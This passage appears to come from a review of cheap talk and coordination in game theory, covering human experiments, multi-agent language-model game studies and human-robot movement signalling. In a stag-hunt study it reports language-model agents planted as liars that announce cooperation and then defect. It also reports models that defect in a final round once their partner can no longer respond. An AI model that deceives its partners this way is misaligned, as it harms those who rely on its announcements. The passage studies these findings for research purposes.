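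These percentages assume that agents reason all the way to an equilibrium, which people may not do. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) reworks Farrell's game with level-k thinking, in which each player starts from a naive guess about its partner and reasons only a few steps beyond it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that the coordination rate in this model hardly depends on how far the players' preferences differ. With unlimited talk, the rate is higher than Farrell's unless the preferences are fairly close.

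### When only one agent speaks

Suppose A can send a message and B can't. If A says "I'll build the frame", B's best response is to build the drawers. Their choices then fit every time, and A earns 2 while B earns 1.

B gets the worse job, but it still earns more than the 0.93 it could expect if both agents announced at once, and even an endless exchange of announcements would leave it slightly below 1. B therefore does better by listening than by exchanging announcements, though it would do best as the only speaker. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) also found one-way messages the most effective in laboratory experiments. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that language models playing a repeated version of the game did not reliably gain from two-way communication.

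One-way talk works less well if the listener knows something that should affect the decision. Ganguly and Ray (2023) analysed a battle of the sexes game in which each player has private information about its own type, such as how strongly it prefers its favourite outcome. If the players speak simultaneously, then under some conditions it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth and act on what they hear. This can't be an equilibrium if only one of them speaks, and full honesty isn't an equilibrium if they speak one after the other.

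### When an announcement deserves belief

In Farrell's model, players do what they announced if their announcements are compatible, although nothing forces them to. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener should expect players to do what they announced.

An announcement is self-committing if the speaker does best to carry it out once the listener believes it. If A says "I'll build the frame" and thinks B believes it, A expects B to build the drawers, so A wants to build the frame. An announcement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If A secretly meant to build the drawers, convincing B that A would build the frame would leave them with two sets of drawers. "I'll build the frame" therefore has both properties, as does "I'll build the drawers".

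In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, two partners on a joint project each earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but if only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. A partner who promises to work hard wants the other to work hard whatever it plans to do itself, and it earns more by slacking even if the other believes the promise. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk can't get both partners to work hard if they care only about these payoffs.

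Even a message with both properties achieves nothing if the listener ignores it. If B ignores what A says, A may as well send noise, and if A sends noise, B is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it an absurd prediction for people who share a language. Such people start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

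Machines from different makers may not have that starting point. The Hanabi partners with mismatched colour codes wanted the same thing, but sharing a goal wasn't enough for them to work out what a hint meant.

### Claims about what an agent can do

A claim about capability can't be self-committing, because an agent can choose its plan after it speaks but not its capability. The claim's credibility depends on whether the speaker would also want to make it if it were false.

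In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company wants to put a worker, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, she can tell the company her ability and it can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she'll claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from this.

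Claims of inability can be just as suspect. In the dispute over the frame, B could say "I can't build drawers". If A believes this, A does best to build the drawers itself, and B gets the frame and earns 2. B gains whether or not the claim is true, so A learns nothing from it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. The paper also shows that cheap talk can become partly informative again if a message lowers some types' payoffs slightly more than others'. For example, A might learn something from B's claim if denying a real skill would lose B a little work later.

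Often the speaker only wants to exaggerate a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still convey something by reporting a range instead of an exact value. Suppose that, as far as A knows, B's lifting limit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 40 kg. A wants an accurate estimate, while B wants A's estimate to be 4 kg too high. Exact figures won't work, because if A took B's figure at face value, B would add 4 kg, and if A subtracted 4 kg to compensate, B would add 8 kg.

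But B can credibly say whether its limit is above or below 12 kg. A then uses the middle of that range as its estimate, which is 6 kg for the lower range and 26 kg for the upper. If B's limit is exactly 12 kg, it would like A to estimate 16 kg, and both estimates are 10 kg away from that. If B's limit is lower, it prefers the estimate of 6 kg, and if its limit is higher, it prefers 26 kg, so B has no reason to lie about which range its limit is in.

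If B wanted to exaggerate by only 1 kg, it could credibly distinguish up to four ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 10 kg or more, only babbling would be possible. Higher ranges are always wider, so the highest claims are the least precise. Crawford notes that full honesty is possible only when the two sides' preferences are identical, and that babbling remains an equilibrium even then. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

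### Aumann's objection

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann questioned whether players should trust an agreement just because each would want to keep it if the other did. The usual illustration is a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

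"I'll hunt stag" is self-committing because, if A thinks B believes it, A expects 9 from the stag and only 8 from rabbits. But even if A is cautious and has already decided on rabbits, it still wants B to go after the stag, because A gets 8 from rabbits without competition and 7 with it. A would therefore say "stag" whatever it was planning, so B learns nothing from the announcement. Yet the stag is worth trying only if B is more than 87.5 per cent sure that A will join in. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a hare hunter got 0 whatever its partner did, so it had nothing to gain by lying.

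Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). Much depends on when A makes up its mind. A's message is worthless if A chose rabbits before speaking, but if A decides afterwards, believing that it has persuaded B gives it a good reason to choose the stag. Farrell and Rabin stress that talk can change the speaker's incentives in this way. They accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal, and Charness's experiment with one-way messages supported their suspicion.

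Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* explains why an announcement might still help. In their level-k model, the most naive player picks an action at random and honestly announces it. A player one step up expects its partner to act at random, so as a speaker it hunts rabbits, which have an average payoff of 7.5, compared with 4.5 for the stag. As a listener, it believes what it hears. A player two steps up expects its partner to believe it, so it says "stag" and hunts the stag. If both players are at least two steps up, they get the stag. Players also slightly prefer honesty, which decides what they say when they have nothing to gain either way.

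In this account, messages matter because players aren't certain that their partners understand the game, which seems a reasonable doubt to have about a stranger. The model also fits a pattern in experiments, where two-way talk tends to work better when partners need reassurance, as in the stag hunt, and one-way talk tends to work better when one player has to give way.

Visible preparations could reassure teammates without words. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026), hunters can see whether their partners are equipped for stags or rabbits, and can change their plans in response. As these observations become more precise and plans become easier to change, the hunters almost always end up hunting the stag, provided that they occasionally make small mistakes. The result depends on each hunter being able to veto the stag hunt, because a hunter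 can then prepare for it without much risk and back out if its partner turns up with a rabbit snare.

### Deciding whose proposal prevails

When both agents can talk and neither wants to yield, they need a way to choose between their proposals. Putting one agent in charge gives the same result as one-way talk: the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. Both must know who is in charge, or they'll both give orders. The follower gets the worse job every time, and a leader that doesn't know what the follower can do may assign it the wrong one.

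A coin toss that both can see is fairer. Each agent has an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither has a reason to ignore the result, since an agent whose partner is about to build the frame does best to build the drawers. Agents without a coin can get the same effect by talking. In Farrell and Rabin's version, both players say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They choose one player's favourite if the words match and the other's if they differ. A player that picks its word at random gives both an equal chance, whatever its partner does. But a player that hears the other's word first can decide the outcome. The players also have to agree beforehand on what the words will decide. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would often manage this, and think it more likely that each would argue for its own favourite. Random choice also ignores skill, so a clumsy agent may get to build the frame.

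Turn-taking also gives each agent 1.5 on average, but only if they keep working together. Even then, they have to decide who goes first, which is the original dispute with less at stake. The turns may also differ in value if one cabinet has a much more valuable frame than the next.

Agents can sometimes avoid negotiating by choosing whichever option stands out, but that option may not be a good one. Farrell and Rabin imagine two friends who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If the friends can't talk, the station is the obvious place to meet, and each gets a payoff of 1. Talking lets one of them name a good restaurant, which raises the payoff to 3 each. When partners want different things, a fixed convention may work better than talk because they don't have to bargain. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems also rely on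 set rules instead of bargaining. But the convention must already be in place. An option that merely stands out helps much less when interests conflict, as Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) discuss.

Partners can also combine talk with convention. Rabin's *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* explores how players can do better by negotiating over only a few prominent options. Making the agreement binding doesn't ensure a good choice. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, Gavan (2025) analyses talks in which players keep making proposals until they confirm each other's, and finds that they can still commit to an inefficient outcome.

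### When partners disagree about what is fair

Partners could instead agree to do whatever is fair. In the dispute over the frame, this is easy if they have a coin, because any impartial principle would let them toss it. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) examine a harder case with asymmetric outcomes. Suppose that A earns 4 and B earns 1 if A builds the frame, and both earn 2 if B builds it. They still earn nothing if they clash.

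| What the agents should maximise | A builds the frame | B builds the frame | Fair coin | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total earnings (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A builds it |
| The lower of the two earnings (egalitarian) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B builds it |
| The product of the two earnings (Nash) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Toss the coin |

Each principle is impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' names would make no difference, but each leads to a different outcome. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash normative disagreement. Impartiality can still rule out some demands. If one outcome pays the agents 15 and 10 and another pays them 1 and 11, no impartial principle supports the second, even though one agent slightly prefers it.

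How each agent's maker measures success can also matter. If B's maker doubled all of B's numbers, the outcomes would be worth 4 and 2, or 2 and 4, and the utilitarian and egalitarian principles would no longer favour either agent. The Nash principle would still lead to a coin toss, because rescaling one agent's earnings doesn't change which product is largest. But under the Nash principle, improving the available payoffs can leave one of the agents worse off.

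Stastny and colleagues tested how learning agents that trained separately work together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually managed it. In games like the lopsided frame dispute, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both used the same principle, and much worse if they used different ones. One training method taught agents to punish partners for breaking the cooperative plan. In a coin-collecting game, these agents sometimes punished a partner that was only following a different idea of fairness.

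As a remedy, they gave an agent several acceptable principles. If its partner seemed to be following a different one from the set, the agent picked again at random, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. In the coin game, where 0 means a breakdown and 1 the best result under one of the principles, a strictly utilitarian agent paired with one that also cared about inequality scored 0.12. Making the utilitarian agent flexible raised this to 0.91, while making only its partner flexible raised it to 0.69. When the two inflexible agents swapped roles, they scored 0.92. Presumably trouble arose only when the agent with the better deal was inflexible.

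The drawback of flexibility is that a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's principle. Stastny and colleagues prove that this drawback is hard to avoid. Suppose two agents insist on different principles, and each principle would produce an equilibrium if both followed it. Then neither agent can get more than it would under the principle that is worse for it. In the lopsided dispute, if one agent insists on the utilitarian outcome and the other on the egalitarian one, A can get at most 2 and B at most 1. An agent designed to do better than this against stubborn partners can be exploited. This holds even if the agents can exchange messages that both understand.

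The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs exactly. Strangers would have to ask each other about theirs, and a principle that depends on the answers gives them a reason to lie. Under the utilitarian principle, B could win the frame by claiming it was worth 4 to B instead of 2, because the total would then appear to be 6 instead of 5.

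## Tests of announcements in games: people and language models

Economists have tested the theory of announcements by paying people to play the games, and computer scientists have since given similar games to language models. Both set the payoffs and decide who may speak. If groups of players differ only in who may speak, the researchers can attribute a difference in coordination to the communication.

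### People who want different outcomes

In the usual design, as Crawford describes it, researchers pair people at random for many rounds without telling them who their partner is. After each round, players learn what their partner did, and they earn money according to their points. Changing partners keeps two people from taking turns or building trust, so each round is fairly close to a meeting between strangers.

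Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared four versions of a game in which each player prefers a different outcome. In one, neither player could make an announcement. In another, one randomly chosen player could. In the other two, both players made announcements at the same time, either once or in three rounds. An announcement could only name the action the player planned to take.

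| Who could speak | Choices fit | In theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% or 48% | 38% |
| Both players, once | 55% | 49% |
| Both players, three times | 63% | 50% |
| One player | 95% | 100% |

The results come from Crawford's survey and Agranov's later review in *Communication in Games*, which gives the higher figure for play without talk. The theoretical rates are for a game where each player's favourite outcome pays three times as much as the other, as in Ellingsen and Östling's example of Farrell's model. Crawford considers the results very close to Farrell's predictions. The predicted ranking is certainly right, and extra rounds of talk did leave many disputes unsettled, but 63 per cent is well above the 50 per cent that Farrell's players could reach with these payoffs. The level-k version of the model, which predicts higher rates when talks are long, may describe people better.

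One-way talk nearly always produced the speaker's favourite outcome. Something similar happens in the volunteer's dilemma, where someone has to do a costly job and everyone would rather someone else did it. Agranov reviews an experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf in which one member of a group of three could say whether they meant to volunteer. Most said they didn't, and one of the other two then usually volunteered. The group got the job done more reliably, but only the speaker benefited.

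A suggestion from outside the game can also help players coordinate. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio didn't let players speak, but publicly suggested one of several outcomes to them. When there were three equally good and fair outcomes, a suggestion raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent. Only 16 per cent of pairs reached the suggested outcome when it was unfair, and between 17 and 25 per cent did when it was inefficient. In theory these suggestions should have worked too, because a player who expects their partner to follow one does best to follow it as well. Players evidently didn't expect their partners to follow them.

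Talk helps much less in the game of chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve, but both swerving is tolerable. Duffy and Feltovich found that one-way announcements raised the share of pairs who reached an equilibrium only from 48 to 53 per cent. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, talk can even lower players' average earnings when they want different things and a mismatch still pays fairly well.

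Most of these experiments let participants choose only between fixed messages, so they may understate how much talk can help. Wang and Houser studied a game with no conflict of interest and found that free-form messages improved coordination because people expressed an attitude as well as an intention, and their partners considered both. A fixed format that let people express both worked just as well as free text.

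### People who need reassurance

In the stag hunt, players agree on the best outcome but need reassurance before they risk trying for it. *Communication in Coordination Games*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, used a version in which two players who both took the risk got 1,000 points each. A player who took the safe option got 800 regardless, and one who took the risk alone got nothing. So a player could expect to gain from taking the risk only if they thought the other was more than 80 per cent likely to take it too.

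In the second half of the 22 rounds, pairs who couldn't talk almost never both hunted the stag, while 53 per cent of pairs did with one-way talk and 90 per cent with two-way talk. The one-way figure had been 65 per cent in the first half, so experience seems to have made people more cautious. In games that included a cooperative option, however, Cooper and colleagues found that one-way talk made the best equilibrium more common, but two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures.

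A player in that stag hunt who chose the safe option had nothing to gain by lying, so the game was not a full test of Aumann's objection. Charness used payoffs that do reward the lie. In one of his three versions, they were those of the stag hunt with 9, 8, 7 and 0, multiplied by ten. The players were students in Barcelona. In each round, one member of each pair marked a choice on a slip of paper beginning "I intend to play", and the experimenters passed the slip to the partner. In another treatment, the sender had to commit to an action before filling in the slip, and the receiver knew this.

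| Order of events | Senders who announced the stag | Players who hunted it | Pairs who both hunted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, then action | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Action, then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| No message | – | 35% | 16% |

When the message came first and announced the stag, both the sender and the receiver hunted it about 94 per cent of the time. The size of the risk made little difference. Across the three versions, the confidence a player needed to justify hunting the stag ranged from 67 to 88 per cent, but the share of successful pairs stayed between 84 and 88 per cent.

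When the action came first, the outcome depended heavily on the group. Charness rematched players only within groups of six. In one group everyone hunted the stag after every announcement of it, while in another they did so in only 3 of 46 choices. These groups did not differ significantly from those without messages on Charness's strictest statistical test, although less strict tests suggested a small benefit. Either way, the order of action and message mattered, as Farrell had expected.

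To test whether people simply feel bound by what they put in writing, Charness had another set of players send the same slips in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only about one in ten of them did. Their partners weren't fooled and cooperated just as rarely.

Charness also tried to find out why one-way talk had worked so much better in Barcelona than in the earlier experiment. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, both players hunted the stag in 72 per cent of his pairs. Much of the shortfall came from senders who chose the safe option and honestly said so, as they had no reason to hide it. Clark, Kay and Sefton had found far less trust with two-way talk and payoffs that reward lying. Their players announced the stag 81 per cent of the time but hunted it only 42 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without talk. When Charness used the same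 payoffs with one-way talk, 84 per cent of pairs succeeded. The difference may come from the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of a computer, or what students in different places expect of each other.

Agranov compares the later stag-hunt studies and finds that one-way messages are highly effective when both players gain equally, while two-way messages work less consistently. This complicates the rule that one speaker is best for settling disputes and two are best for reassurance. If only one player gains from reaching the better equilibrium, talk has little effect. Agranov also finds talk more effective with two players than with more, but this comes from comparing separate studies, and none has tested group size and talk together.

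### Talk about things only the speaker knows

In most of these games, the players know everything except what their partner will do. Claims about capability are more like messages in games where each player has a private fact to report. Fewer experiments have tested games of that kind. In a battle of the sexes studied by Hu and others in 2020 (a different group from the one that studied Hanabi), each player privately knew how much it stood to gain. Players tended to exaggerate, but talk still helped them coordinate. When their messages differed, they most often chose the outcome favoured by the player who claimed the higher gain. Free-form conversation worked much better than fixed messages. It raised coordination to 85 per cent and nearly doubled earnings.

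Palfrey and Rosenthal gave each member of a three-person group a private cost of contributing to a shared project. After one round of announcements, the groups were very successful at getting the contributions they needed. They also had some success in getting them from the members with the lowest costs, even though those members had an incentive to hide that their costs were low. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to dividing work by ability, though a cost in points is much simpler to report than a skill.

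People can also build a signalling system from nothing. Two experiments by Blume and colleagues gave players meaningless messages and scrambled the labels so that ordinary language was no help. When the players' interests were close, useful signals usually emerged, though more slowly than with a shared language. But these players had many rounds to learn, and a team of strangers may have to coordinate correctly on its first attempt.

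### One word in a group of language models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four language models played a stag hunt together. Before choosing, each could broadcast a single word to the others. In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when they could send the word. In groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. Models from the same family presumably reason alike, which would help them cooperate even without communicating. The more advanced models GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

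This is a large effect for one word, but the game is a favourable case because everyone prefers the same outcome and the obvious word to send is the name of the action that leads to it. The result is also somewhat fragile. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) repeated the game over five rounds with the same four model families and no planted liars. All four players hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds, and the share of players choosing it fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the last.

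More cooperation doesn't always leave the models better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a common pot, the pot grows by a fixed multiple, and everyone gets an equal share. Players could then pay to punish one another.

| Growth of the pot | Talk | Tokens contributed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | No | 48% | 184 |
| 1.6 times | Yes | 71% | 128 |
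| 4 times | No | 55% | 458 |
| 4 times | Yes | 100% | 480 |

With the smaller multiple, each token that one of the four players contributes returns only 0.4 tokens to its owner, so players are strongly tempted to let others contribute. Players exploited and punished models that announced cooperation, and earnings fell by almost a third even though contributions rose. With a multiple of 4, contributing a token costs its owner nothing, and talk led all players to contribute all their tokens.

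### Steadier play among small models

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari studied a different effect of talk, on whether an agent sticks with the same action from one round to the next. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, played a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game (similar to chicken) and a game called Harmony, in which option A is best whatever the partner does. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the names of the games, and presented each game in six settings, such as business, teamwork or international relations. For every combination of model, game and setting, 100 pairs played ten rounds with one-sentence messages and another 100 played without messages, making 19,200 pairs in all.

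On average, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Agents were significantly steadier with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five, all in the social or team settings. The results also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Combinations steadier / less steady, out of 24 |
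|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 24 / 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 24 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 13 / 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 10 / 2 |

The measure tracks how steadily agents play, not how well they coordinate. In the dispute over the cabinet, it gives a perfect score to two agents that both always build the frame, even though they never finish a cabinet. Two agents that take turns with the frame finish every cabinet, but they switch jobs every time. The measure also treats an agent that always chooses A the same as one that always chooses B, even in Harmony, where B is always the worse option.

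An agent that switches often can still be predictable. An agent that chose at random each round, with no memory of the last, would switch at most half the time. Qwen and Granite switched far more than that because they were mostly alternating between A and B. In 591 of the 600 pairs of Qwen agents that played Harmony without messages, both agents switched after every round, so a partner could have predicted their next move exactly.

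Lorè and colleagues suggest that a model may alternate simply because it avoids repeating its last action. They did not vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds, so they can't tell whether the alternation came from strategy or from this habit. If it came from habit, the messages worked partly by breaking it, and a model without the habit would gain less from them.

The outcomes are evidence that talk improved coordination here. With messages, both agents chose A 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game. A is the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag in the stag hunt. Average earnings rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, where the most an agent could earn in a round was 5.

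### What swapped and dummy messages reveal

To find out what the messages were doing, Lorè and colleagues went back to recorded games and changed only the latest message in the prompt. They then measured the probability p that the model would choose A. If this is p₁ in one round and p₂ in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

expected switching = (p₂ − p₁)² + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

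The squared term is large when the model's probability of choosing A changes a lot between rounds, and the other two are large when that probability is near 0.5 within a round. For example, a model that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds has an expected switching rate of 0.18, all of it from randomness within rounds. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, that randomness still contributes 0.18, but the change between rounds adds 0.64.

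The next table shows how many percentage points expected switching fell compared with no message. A negative number means the model became less steady.

| Message in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| The partner's message, labelled as the model's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
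| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Both the content of a message and its label affected how steady Qwen's choices were. A real message from the partner steadied them by 21 points more than unrelated text with the same label. Moving the partner's words under the model's own name removed most of the benefit. Real messages reduced both kinds of switching, while unrelated text mostly made Qwen favor one choice more strongly within a round and did little to stop that preference from changing.

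However, Qwen's own message worked just as well as its partner's when it was labeled as the partner's. Both players in a pair ran on the same model, so their messages may have been very similar. Even so, the steadying effect apparently didn't require information about what this particular partner was planning.

The other models responded differently. Falcon became about as steady after unrelated text as after a real message, so any text may have been enough. The latest message did not make Granite steadier, although talk had cut its switching by 74 points over whole games. That effect must have built up in some other way, perhaps through earlier messages, Granite's own statements or the history of play that the talk had produced.

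A further test showed that the effect of a message on the models depended on the partner's recent behaviour. Lorè and colleagues inserted a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or the sender's own interest. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points when the partner had just chosen A, but lowered it by 24 points when the partner had just chosen B. The pattern was similar in Granite.

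Lorè and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen and Falcon, that separated cooperative messages from selfish ones, and removed it while the models played the prisoner's dilemma. When they removed it at one late layer, the rate at which Qwen switched its choice between rounds rose from 6 to 70 per cent, though it was still confident within each round. They did not compare this with removing a random direction, so Qwen's steadiness may depend on this part of the model but not specifically on the message content.

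### When talk doesn't help, or helps a liar

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. Each agent had a cooperative or a selfish personality, and the pairs played in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, for either one round or ten. Llama always did at least as well in Vietnamese when the agents could talk as when they couldn't, but in English and Arabic it often did slightly better without talking. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o went from almost always mismatching to moderate coordination when it couldn't talk, but improved only slightly when it could.

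Each configuration had only ten runs and the confidence intervals were wide, so the differences between languages may not replicate. The weak overall result is less surprising given that both models in a pair could speak, since two-way talk also helped people least in this game. A test in which only one model speaks would be a better comparison with the human result of 95 per cent.

The same research group also ran a prisoner's dilemma. Talk made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English tests but less so in Vietnamese, and it made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. An agent that can't rely on the same words having the same effect in another language has a poor observer model, even when the translation is accurate. (Native speakers had checked the translations of the game.)

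El Mir and colleagues planted liars in the four-player stag hunt. The liars always broadcast "stag" and then hunted the hare. The stag paid 10 points each if all four players chose it and nothing otherwise, while the hare always paid 3, so a single liar made the 10-point payoff impossible. In the first round, 98 per cent of the other players trusted the announcements and chose the stag. By the second round 43 per cent did, and only 23 per cent did when there were two liars.

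Once a liar has shown that it will never cooperate, the sensible response is to hunt hares. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did so for the rest of the game and earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying for the stag and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues treat these as two stable types of model, but two other models' behavior varied with the number of players. GPT-4o abandoned the stag for good in every four-player game where it had an honest role, but in fewer than half of those with five or six players. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model they tested, gave up on the stag in all 17 of its four-player games and in 8 of 14 with six players.

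A less consistent liar, which kept its word only half the time, earned 2.64 points a round, compared with 2.37 for the honest players. The honest players still chose the stag 61 per cent of the time overall, and all four players hunted it in 12 per cent of rounds.

El Mir and colleagues then removed the liars and limited which messages each model could see. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted the stag.

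| Messages a player could see | Models told of the limits | Models not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Those of two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central player's (who saw everyone's) | 0% | 80% |

Missing messages alone did little harm, since models that saw messages from only two neighbours coordinated perfectly when they weren't warned that others were hidden. El Mir and colleagues suspect that the warning made models treat the players whose messages were hidden as a risk. However, the warning may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts without it also left out the number of players. This version scored 100 per cent instead of 70 even when all messages were visible, so the wording had some effect that didn't depend on hidden messages.

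### Newer models, and the step to real tasks

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games using the rules and the history of earlier rounds. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are more capable than those in the talk experiments. The results are a baseline for experiments on talk. Coordination scores fell in a fairly narrow range, from 0.62 to 0.85, and messages could still improve them. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

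Past behaviour was sometimes a poor guide to what a model would do next. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds of repeated games, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Versions from the same company also differed widely. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. A partner that has learned what to expect from one version may therefore have to relearn this for the next. It would be useful to know whether an announcement before the final round distinguishes a model that will keep cooperating from one that won't.

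In all these games, it is easy to tell whether an announcement was true because there are usually two actions, the messages refer to them directly, and the researcher can compare what a player said with what it did. In an open task, "I'll handle the frame" could cover many different plans, and there is no payoff table to show why the speaker might want to mislead. Better results after talk wouldn't prove that the message was informative, since Falcon responded even to unrelated text. To test that, a researcher would need to check whether the listener predicts the speaker's actions better after a real message than after a plausible substitute.

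Players in these games are also always able to do what they announce. A player who chooses to hunt the stag always succeeds if the others join in, so a broken announcement can only mean that the player lied or changed its mind. The experiments with private costs and preferences come closer to testing claims about ability, but the experimenter tells each player its own cost or preference. An agent that has misjudged its own skill could mislead its partner with an honest message.

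## Experiments with people working beside robots and software agents

People working side by side often have no time to announce what they will do, so they convey some of it through their movements. A volleyball player about to pass to the right may exaggerate the movement so that her teammates can tell where the ball is going. Psychologists call this implicit signaling sensorimotor communication. Experiments on how people do it provide a comparison for robots whose movements make their intentions clear and for software agents that display their plans.

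### How people move when a partner needs to know

Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, asked pairs of people to tap a series of targets in time with each other without speaking. Only the leader of each pair knew where the targets were. Leaders raised their hands higher when the target was further away, so a follower could tell a near target from a far one before the hand came down. They did this only when the follower could see the whole movement, which suggests that the extra height was a signal to the follower, since a side effect of knowing the target should have appeared even when part of the movement was hidden.

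In a second experiment, the leaders' adjustments also helped independent observers predict the targets. The signal therefore didn't depend on a code that the pair had worked out in private, which suggests that strangers could use it too. But the observers had arms like the leaders', and a person watching an unfamiliar robot has less knowledge on which to base a prediction.

It is harder to show that exaggeration improves the joint result. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes an experiment in which pairs tried to finish simple movements at the same moment. When they could see each other, they exaggerated their movements and were better synchronised. However, seeing a partner probably helps with timing even without exaggeration, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

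Exaggerating a movement takes effort and can spoil the action, as when a footballer who disguises a penalty kick misses the goal. In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) treat signalling as a trade-off between the drawbacks of departing from the usual movement and the partner's better chance of recognising the action. In their model, a person exaggerates only as much as is worthwhile.

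They fitted the model to data from pairs who had to grasp a bottle-shaped object together, either at the top or at the bottom, when only the leader knew which. Leaders exaggerated their movements, raising their hands more than usual when reaching for the top and lowering them more than usual when reaching for the bottom. The model fitted best when the amount of exaggeration changed during a single reach. It isn't clear from the data whether leaders stopped signalling once the follower seemed to understand or needed to aim carefully at the end.

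A signaller also needs to know which alternatives the partner is considering. When Pezzulo and colleagues simulated reaches to three targets (left, centre and right), a leftward reach needed a larger and longer detour to rule out the centre than to rule out the right. A signaller who wrongly thought the right target was the only alternative the partner was considering would stop signalling too soon.

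People don't always exaggerate visibly, though. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles that stood 5 cm apart. In some trials the experimenter ignored them. In others he watched, and they had to make their target as clear as possible through movement alone. When he watched, they took longer (750 milliseconds on average instead of 650) and opened their hands widest earlier in the reach (59 per cent of the way through instead of 71). They also often changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from above. Few took a noticeably curved path. The two people who exaggerated a lot in the pilot phase already knew about the research.

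The camera could only pick up detours of about 15 cm or more, and an earlier experiment had measured deviations of 1.6 cm at most. So these people may have exaggerated their movements by amounts too small to see in the video.

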